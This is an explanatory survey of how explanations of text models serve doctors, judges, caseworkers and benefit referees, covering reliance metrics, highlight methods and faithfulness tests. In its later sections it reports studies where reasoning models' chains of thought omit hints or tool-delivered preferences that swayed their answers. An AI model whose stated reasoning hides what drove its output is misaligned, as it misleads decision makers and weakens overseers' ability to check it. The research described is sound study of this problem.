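# Explaining Language Technology to Non-Experts Who Make High-Stakes Decisions

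## Text models in consequential decisions and the people who use them

A text model is any computer system that classifies, retrieves, translates or writes human language. Such systems are built in the field of natural language processing (NLP), whose best-known products are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Doctors, judges, caseworkers, fact-checkers and members of the public now consult text models before making decisions that can cause someone to lose money, health or liberty, and most of them know little about how the models work. One response is to provide explanations. Here, an explanation is any text, marking or figure that accompanies a model's output and gives the reader some information about why the model produced it. Researchers have built many kinds of explanation and tested them in many ways, but how much they help the person making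 the decision, or the person whose case it is, is less clear.

### An unemployment appeal in Nevada

People in Nevada who are denied unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR). The referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The department built up a large backlog of appeals during the pandemic and turned to Google for a tool to speed them up. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the hearing takes place on Zoom, software transcribes it, and a model compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law. The referee then receives a recommended decision and checks the findings and the sections of law behind it.

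By March 2026 the department was about to start using the tool. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the contract sets a target of state workers finding the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. Officials expected the tool to draft a ruling in five minutes, after which human review could take another ten to thirty. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both problems had been fixed. The department does not need claimants' consent to use the tool.

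In its award entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR claimed a cut of up to 75% in turnaround time, which is hard to reconcile with the tool still being tested the following year. The department also stressed that referees keep full authority over every decision. Formally they do, but what a referee can do with that authority in ten to thirty minutes depends on what she can find out about the draft.

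Four parties have a stake in that draft, and each needs something different from an explanation. The developer, here Google, wants to find faults. When the tool cites the wrong statute, an engineer must determine whether the search step retrieved the wrong document or the model's output misstated the right one, and may look inside the model to do so. The decision maker, here the referee, must decide whether to sign the draft in a single appeal. The person affected, here the claimant, did not choose the tool. She needs an explanation of why she lost that lets her judge whether the ruling is wrong and what she could do about it. In some places the law entitles her to one. Auditors and regulators look at all the cases together. In Nevada that role falls partly to the Governor's Technology Office, which sets statewide policy on AI, and partly to legislators who want more oversight than the policy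 provides.

In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) sorted explanations by the people who want them. They match physicians with "local" explanations, which concern one output, and scientists with "global" ones, which concern the model's general behavior. A referee, like a physician, needs local explanations. They point out that a regulator may not need any single decision explained, only assurance that the model performs about equally well for two groups of people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested that someone making a decision at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while someone searching a system for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

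One document can serve two of these parties. The ruling that the Nevada tool drafts includes reasons, which the referee reads to check the result and the claimant later reads to understand it. Those reasons justify the outcome legally but do not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

### Stakes, expertise and current use

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that nobody needs an explanation when a bad result has no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice so thoroughly that they can trust it despite its imperfections. High-stakes decisions don't meet the first condition, because an error takes income, treatment, liberty or legal status from someone, or misinforms a large public, and correcting it can take months. Text models that summarise hearings or suggest diagnoses mostly don't meet the second either, because nobody can list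 in advance all the ways they might fail.

A non-expert user is someone without training in machine learning. The term covers both professionals and lay users. A professional, such as a doctor, a lawyer or the Nevada referee, is trained in the field of the decision and can check a model's output against their own knowledge. A lay user, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a test result, has no training in either machine learning or the field of the decision and must judge the output in some other way. Calderon and Reichart also distinguish expertise from familiarity with NLP models.

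Many professionals who make high-stakes decisions have had little or no training in AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 27% of its 1,692 US respondents had received no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of the rest had received a lot. Yet 72% used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Another 28% had AI summarise patients' charts, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis. Some physicians thought their patients were using AI too, with 30% saying that most of them probably were.

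Of 112 US federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). They used the tools mostly for legal research. About 45% said their court administration provided no training. The researchers had contacted 502 randomly selected judges, and those who replied may be more interested in AI than those who didn't.

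A model can shape a decision without recommending anything. British asylum caseworkers have two tools, one that summarises interview transcripts and one that searches and summarises policy on the countries people flee. The Home Office presents both as aids for decision makers in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the minister, Norris (2026), stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers cannot use the summariser to decide a claim. The campaigners Open Rights Group object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that both tools write new text and can therefore leave out facts that matter to the decision. The minister's statement can be true and still not address this risk, because a caseworker who reads the summary instead of the transcript bases the decision on whatever the summary contains.

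The best models now outperform physicians on written medical cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored plans for diagnostic tests from 0 to 100. The model Opus averaged 90.3 and physicians 66.9, and the gap for initial treatment was slightly wider. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which an older model, a 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. The model worked only from written hospital records, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. In OpenAI's own test of clinical conversations, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and the internet, according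 to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In law, the top model in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a set of legal reasoning tasks, got about one answer in nine wrong in October 2026 (88.56% correct).

All these comparisons test a model alone or compare it with a person working alone. In a clinic or a tribunal, the model and the person work together, and a reviewer whose judgement is less accurate than the model's can make the result either better or worse.

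### Faithful, plausible, useful

Explanations of text models come in several forms. A highlight marks the input words that most influenced the output. A natural language explanation gives reasons in prose, usually written by the model itself. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Some systems also show evidence, meaning the source passages that the output is said to be based on.

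Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, judges all such forms of explanation on three qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to people. Utility is how much it helps its user achieve a goal, which for a referee is ruling correctly. Sun warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can be unfaithful and can give users unwarranted confidence.

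In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker loses her benefit because her employer wrote on a form that she "abandoned" her job. She appeals, and testifies at the hearing that her manager had told her to stay at home. The word "abandoned" on the form leads a text model to wrongly recommend that the referee reject her appeal.

One possible explanation is a printout of several thousand importance scores, one for each fragment of the file. It may be faithful, recording the influence of that word exactly, but no referee could read it. Another is a smooth paragraph about the statute on leaving work without good cause, with no mention of the form. It is plausible but misstates what drove the output, and it makes a bad ruling easier to sign. A third is a muddled paragraph that cites page 14 of the transcript for something page 14 does not contain. It is neither faithful nor convincing, but when the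 referee checks page 14, she finds the testimony about the manager and allows the appeal. The third explanation is the best of the three for her purpose, but neither a test of faithfulness nor a survey of readers' opinions would have shown that.

Calderon and Reichart make a related distinction between an interpretability method, which extracts an insight from a model, and an explanation, which also communicates that insight to a particular audience in terms it can understand. Extraction alone produces the printout of scores, and they observe that most NLP research concerns this step.

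### Trust, reliance and the accuracy of the team

A tool's usefulness shows in the decisions people make with it, and their opinions of the tool are a poor guide to those decisions. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is a behaviour, what the user does with the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that either can occur without the other. For example, a referee may sign the drafts of a tool he distrusts because forty appeals are waiting, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may still write every ruling before opening the draft.

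Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually call reliance "appropriate" when a user avoids both. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that this usage merges two difficulties, forming a correct belief about how likely the model is to be right and choosing well given the available information. A referee who knows that the tool is right nine times in ten, and who sees no sign that it is wrong about the appeal in front of her, acts sensibly when she accepts its answer. If the ruling turns out wrong, the usual definition still counts her as overreliant. The measure remains useful for comparing groups of users, but it is a poor basis for blaming an individual user.

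How often users follow a model is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they decide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right in 66.7% of cases and users who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Users who override the model exactly where it errs get every case right, while users who override it only where it was correct get 33.3% right. Measuring how rarely people accept wrong answers is also not enough. As *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out, a user who rejects every answer has the lowest possible rate of false trust but gets no benefit from the model.

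Two rates together settle the matter, and Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define both. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user gives the model's answer when that answer is right. The recovery rate is the share in which the user gives the right answer although the model's is wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer does not count as recovery if the user then picks another wrong one. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so the accuracy of person and model together follows by arithmetic:

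team accuracy = model accuracy × agreement rate + (1 − model accuracy) × recovery rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 appeals, a model drafts the right ruling in 900, the accuracy the Nevada contract demands. The other numbers here are invented. Referees accept 95% of the 900 right drafts and correct 30% of the 100 wrong ones, which gives 855 + 30 = 885 correct rulings, or 88.5%. If the referees alone would have ruled correctly in 85% of appeals, the tool has helped them, but the tool alone would have reached 90%. The team therefore falls short of complementary performance, where person and model together do better than either alone, which is the usual argument for keeping a person in the process.

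The team could beat the model in either of two ways. If referees doubled their recovery rate to 60%, team accuracy would rise to 91.5%. If they left recovery at 30% and raised agreement from 95% to 98%, it would rise to 91.2%. The team beats the model only when (1 − model accuracy) × recovery rate is larger than model accuracy × (1 − agreement rate). Each percentage point of lost agreement cancels nine points of recovery when the model is right 90% of the time, but only one and a half when it is right 60% of the time. An explanation that makes users more suspicious of all the model's outputs therefore does more harm as models improve.

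Cohen and colleagues' results fit the formula. One group in their experiments answered questions from the US law school admission test with a model that was right 60% of the time. The formula gives 72.5% accuracy for the group's agreement rate of 89.2% and recovery rate of 47.5%, which matches the accuracy they report. The formula treats all errors as equal, but a claimant who wrongly loses her income may consider that error worse than others.

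### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality, with no human participants. For example, researchers might delete the words that an explanation highlights and check whether the model's output changes. Such tests cost little, and anyone can repeat them on thousands of examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended them chiefly for kinds of explanation already validated in experiments with people, or for methods too immature to test on people.

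In human-grounded evaluation, people work on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Participants can be laypeople, which keeps costs down and allows large samples. The weakness is that a referee needs to notice when the model's output is wrong, which is a different skill from predicting that output.

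In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened version of the task if the participants are experts in the field, and they want results compared with the demanding baseline of how much explanations written by people would have helped. This evidence is the most relevant to the Nevada referee. It is also the slowest and most expensive to collect, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that NLP researchers rarely collect it. The shortage extends beyond text models, since 20 of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices.

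## How explanations of text models are made and checked against the model

Most research on explanations stays at the first of these levels, comparing explanations with the model without involving users. The method of comparison depends on how the explanation is made.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's text model reads the note a nurse types when a patient arrives and outputs a probability that the case has low urgency. One note includes the words "no pain". Anyone who can run the model can delete one or both words and see how the probability changes.

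| Words left in the note | Probability of "low urgency" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "no" only | 0.55 |
| "pain" only | 0.20 |
| "no" and "pain" | 0.90 |

### Highlights

The simplest way to make a highlight is to delete each word in turn, run the model again and record how far the probability falls. Deleting "no" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20, so "no" scores 0.70. Deleting "pain" lowers it to 0.55, so "pain" scores 0.35. The nurse sees "no" in a strong colour and "pain" in a paler one. She may think the scores are shares of the result, but they add up to 1.05, while the two words together raised the probability by only 0.40, because each score includes the full effect of combining the words.

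Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method, LIME, that deletes many words at once. It makes a large number of copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each. Then it fits a simple formula to the results, consisting of a starting value plus a fixed amount for each word present. Copies that still resemble the original count for more. The fit minimises

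Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's probability for copy z, g(z) is the formula's estimate and π(z) is the weight for resemblance. A cap on the number of words keeps the formula short enough to read. The user sees a bar for each word, pointing towards the output or against it.

LIME's scores for the triage note depend on how steeply the weights fall. If all four versions have equal weight, "no" gets 0.375 and "pain" gets 0.025. If the version missing both words has zero weight, they get 0.70 and 0.35. The model and the note are the same in both cases, and the nurse cannot know which setting the developer chose. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

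These highlights can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer who sees this knows that the accuracy figure will not hold elsewhere and can repair the data, but a nurse with only one note in front of her cannot do either.

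Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In the version for models, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes it, each feature is a player and the prediction is the payout. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known method, SHAP, and proved that within a broad class of such scores only one solution has a set of desirable properties. The calculation adds the words in every possible order and averages what each contributes on arrival. Two words allow two orders:

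- "no" adds 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.375.
- "pain" adds 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 if it comes first and 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 if it comes second, an average of 0.025.

These values add up to 0.40, the full distance from 0.50 to 0.90. Calculating them exactly can take a lot of computing time, because two words give four versions of the note and 30 words give more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that SHAP therefore approximates the values by assuming, among other things, that features are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

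The word "pain" has a large effect in both settings. It lowers the probability by 0.30 on its own and raises it by 0.35 after "no", but these effects average to only 0.025. A nurse who sees 0.025 beside "pain" will probably conclude that the word hardly affected the output, and she may worry that the model missed a complaint. She could also wrongly take the small positive number to mean that the model treats pain as slightly reassuring.

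She needs to know about the pair of words, which together add 0.65 beyond the sum of their separate effects (0.90 − 0.55 − 0.20 + 0.50). Some methods score such interactions directly. Sun compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, and found that phrase pairs did best on most measures. Another remedy is to treat a phrase as one unit. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees "no fatigue" as a single item that counts against a diagnosis of flu.

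Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. A text model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives every word a score, so the methods are fast. A popular refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The user again sees coloured words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that mark the text supporting their outputs, notes that gradients have a clear meaning but sometimes behave counterintuitively. It is more critical of highlights that show attention weights, which a network uses to combine words internally, because research had found that these weights generally do not explain predictions faithfully.

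The choice of method matters because different methods have different strengths. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, tested eight methods on one classifier of film reviews, and none was best on every measure. SHAP's highlights came closest to the words that people had marked, but their overlap score was only 0.32 out of 1. The software can also have a language model put the scores into sentences for lay readers. Dhaini and colleagues ask the language model only to word the scores, which avoids invented reasons. However, a correct paraphrase of the triage scores, such as "pain contributed very little", would still mislead the nurse.

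### Training examples, prose and quoted evidence

Other methods look for the training documents that influenced the model's output. Researchers could test a document's influence by retraining the model without it and checking whether the output changes, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation, so they estimate the effect instead. The nurse might see three old notes that hospital staff had labelled as low urgency, and could judge whether those patients resemble hers. Few researchers work on this. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 2% concerned influential training data.

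Sun explains that a model can give a natural language explanation before or after its answer. If the model outputs "low urgency" first and its reasons second, the reasons cannot have influenced the answer. If the reasons come first, they may or may not influence it. The nurse may read the same sentence in both cases, such as "The patient reports no pain, so this case can wait", and cannot tell from it which came first.

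In chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Developers adopted the method because it made answers more accurate, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. At first, users got a chain of thought by asking a model to work step by step. Developers then trained "reasoning models" with rewards for correct answers, and these models write much longer chains, often hundreds of steps.

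Users can compare quoted evidence with its source. For the nurse, the evidence might be a sentence from the hospital's triage guideline. Some systems select passages and pass only those to a second model, which produces the answer. DeYoung and colleagues call such explanations faithful by construction, because the second model receives nothing else. A chatbot that searches documents offers no such guarantee, since it can answer from what it learned in training and attach a passage that happens to agree. Sun tested whether highlights could show how much a model had relied on the passages it was given, and found that even highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators.

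### Explaining why a model is unsure

Most explanations give reasons for the model's answer. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that instead explains why the model is uncertain. CLUE takes a claim and two or three passages of evidence, and works in three steps.

The first step measures uncertainty from the probabilities p that the model gives to three verdicts (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither):

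u = −Σ p × log p

In the first step, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39, and three equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10. In the second step, CLUE uses attention weights to find phrases in the claim and the passages that the model links with each other. It groups the most strongly connected words and has another language model label each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. In the third step, CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt and has the model give a verdict and explain how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence. A variant also weakens the model's attention to all other words while it writes.

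In a hypothetical example, a model checking the claim that a vitamin prevents colds might output, "Probably false, but uncertain, because the first passage reports fewer colds among athletes and the second reports no difference in the general population." A fact-checker given only a figure such as "73% confident" would not know which two passages to compare.

CLUE relies on attention weights, so its explanations need to be checked against the model. Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input and measured how much each changed the model's uncertainty. A faithful explanation should mention insertions with a large effect more often than those with a small one. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between effect and mention was negative for all the models and datasets in the main comparison, between −0.03 and −0.13, so the explanations tended to mention the words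 that mattered less. CLUE raised the correlation to at most 0.102, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so the link between its explanations and the model's uncertainty remains weak. Readers rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful, but the explanations covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had supplied.

### Testing a highlight by deletion

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of whether a highlight is faithful. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when someone deletes the highlighted words, and a large fall means that the model needed them. Sufficiency is the fall when someone keeps only the highlighted words, and here a small fall is better. For the highlight "no" in the triage note, with the rest of the note left unchanged:

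comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35

Highlighting only "pain" does worse on both measures, with 0.35 and 0.70. Highlighting both words gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, but comprehensiveness drops to 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Judged by comprehensiveness, half of the phrase is a better explanation than the whole phrase, although the nurse would want to see the whole phrase.

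The odd result arises because deleting "no" changes the note's message, so that it reports pain. Sun lists this among the general weaknesses of such tests, since deletion can produce texts unlike those the model normally handles or remove context it needs. Earlier work found that deleting whole words measures faithfulness inaccurately, so Dhaini and colleagues instead blank out random parts of each word's numerical representation, and blank out more for some words than for others.

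### Hints that the explanation leaves out

A prose explanation doesn't mark individual words that researchers could delete to test it, so they add something to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, and the chains of thought justified the new answers without mentioning the features.

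In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in the chain of thought 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so length did not indicate that an explanation was complete.

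Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions. The share of reasoning texts that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. A keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer misses most of them. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

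Medical questions gave similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 gave the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the wrong hint, while Claude's did in 51% of cases. Few doctors would type such a line, but a nurse might well add "probably just anxious" to a note. If that remark leads the model to rate the case as low urgency and the explanation cites only the absence of pain, she will mistake the model's answer for independent confirmation of her guess.

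Influences that arrive in documents are even harder to see. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, inserted a user's preferences into scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned. In each place, it was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails and notes. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow it. For all 15 models, the reasoning did so less often when the preference came through the tool than when it came in the message, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed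 the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points. This matters for tools that draft rulings or summaries from case files, because most of what influences them comes from documents.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a large network. On three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test. But many of those chains passed other tests of faithfulness, because the answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots or made the model unlearn a single step. Sampling more chains also made a mention of the hint more likely when the prompt attributed an answer to a Stanford professor. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model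 but below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting.

The objection is right about what "unfaithful" should mean, but it is less reassuring to a user, who normally reads one explanation, not 16. If that explanation omits the factor that decided the case, the omission harms the user just as much whether researchers call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

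Even a complete chain of thought may not show which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off after each step, had the model finish each shortened chain 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a step proposing to recheck the problem setup did not change the probability of reaching that answer. A later, very similar step, proposing to recheck the position of one point, raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign. Language models that read the chains and tried to identify the decisive steps beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. People might do better, but they would be working from the same text. The study used mathematics problems and fairly small models, so the numbers may differ for medical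 or legal text.

A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Results are more favourable when researchers ask what an explanation reveals instead of what it omits. If an explanation reflects how a model reaches its outputs, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do with a slightly different input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model received a short profile, for instance of a patient with chest pain, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models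 then predicted its answer for a second profile that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors get 80% right without the explanation and 86% with it, their error rate falls by 6 of 20 percentage points, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

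A plausible explanation might help predictors even if it was unrelated to how the model works. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model's own workings, but the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that an outsider could supply from the question and answer.

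Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

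The predictors in this experiment were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both language models and people, and the people made predictions before and after seeing an explanation. Mayne and colleagues report that this study also found positive results, though in a single domain.

In a related test, researchers ask the model to edit an input so that its output would change. The edit serves as an explanation, such as "had the note mentioned chest pain, the case would have been urgent". Researchers then run the edited text through the model to check whether the output changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models pass more often, with a rise of 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend among the leading commercial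 models, so size may stop helping at some point.

Behaviour that nobody planned is harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected outputs from real user conversations and had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict the effect of such edits. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions did not improve the predictions, although the same kinds of tools had done well at uncovering behaviour that researchers had planted. The descriptions usually included both the cause and the effect but almost never connected them.

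The results of hint tests and prediction tests can both be correct. For example, an explanation that cites the absence of pain lets a reader predict correctly that a note about severe pain would get a different result, but it can omit the remark about anxiety that decided this case. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes the average explanation and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst one.

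### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should not make high-stakes decisions using opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model itself. Anything simpler must be wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. She recommends using a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short table that assigns points to each symptom.

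Ribeiro and colleagues agree that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful, and they aim instead for an explanation that holds near the input. The explanation can still be inaccurate there, as the triage note shows. If LIME weights all four versions of the note equally, its formula gives about 0.74 for "no pain", where the model gives 0.90, and about 0.36 for "pain" alone, where the model gives 0.20.

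The usual objection to simple models is that they often perform worse, particularly on text. Lundberg and Lee note that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often hard for even experts to interpret. The triage example suggests why text is difficult. A points table that gives each word a fixed value cannot work, because "pain" has to count towards urgency in one note and against it in the next. A designer can add "no pain" as a separate item, but then also needs "denies pain", "pain-free since Tuesday" and many other phrases. The objection is much weaker for pulse, temperature and age, where a points table may do as well as an opaque model.

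The dispute has narrowed since 2019. In a position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, but they state that no one knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design, so explanations after the fact are often the only tools available. Some systems are partly interpretable by design. Those that answer only from selected passages limit what can have influenced the output. Young describes another design that translates a question into program code and runs it, so that the visible steps produce the answer. This works for structured problems but not for the open-ended reasoning that most legal and medical decisions require.

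### What tests without users leave out

Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. Researchers do not agree on how to measure faithfulness, which makes the emphasis on it harder to defend. Sun trained models to score better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 developers and researchers who work with explanations. Of these, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had difficulty explaining results to end users.

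An explanation can pass every test and still leave the nurse unable to tell whether the model's output is right, because the tests compare the explanation with the model and not with the patient's condition. Suppose two patients arrive whose notes contain "no pain". One has a healed cut and needs his stitches out. The other has diabetes and is sweating heavily, and he could be having a heart attack, since diabetes can mask the pain. The model outputs "low urgency" for both and highlights "no pain" for both. Both highlights are faithful, since those words did produce the output, so the tests cannot distinguish the two cases.

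These checks also don't measure what the nurse does next. The highlight might prompt her to ask why a man without pain is sweating, or it might draw her attention from the sweating to the reassuring phrase. Nurses' agreement and recovery rates would show which happens more often, but measuring them requires an experiment with nurses. For a single decision, it may matter little whether the explanation is faithful, as long as it draws her attention to the sweating.

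## What an explanation could add to a decision in theory

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations by how much they improve people's decisions. They use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate how much an explanation could improve decisions, then compare that with how much it actually does. Researchers can do part of this calculation before running an experiment, and for some decisions it will show that no explanation could help much.

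### The room for improvement

A decision problem in this framework consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility, a score for each combination of action and state. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy for a patient who may have a disease. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not ordering it scores 0.5 either way. The expected score of a biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease, and the physician should order one whenever that probability is above 0.5.

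Someone who knows how common the disease is, but nothing about the individual patient, has to treat everyone alike. The best expected score in that position is R_∅. Someone who also has the information about each case, X, can choose the best action patient by patient, and the best expected score is then R_X:

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

R_X = average over cases x of (max over a of E[u(a, s) | x])

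Here u is the utility, a the action, s the state, and E the expected value.

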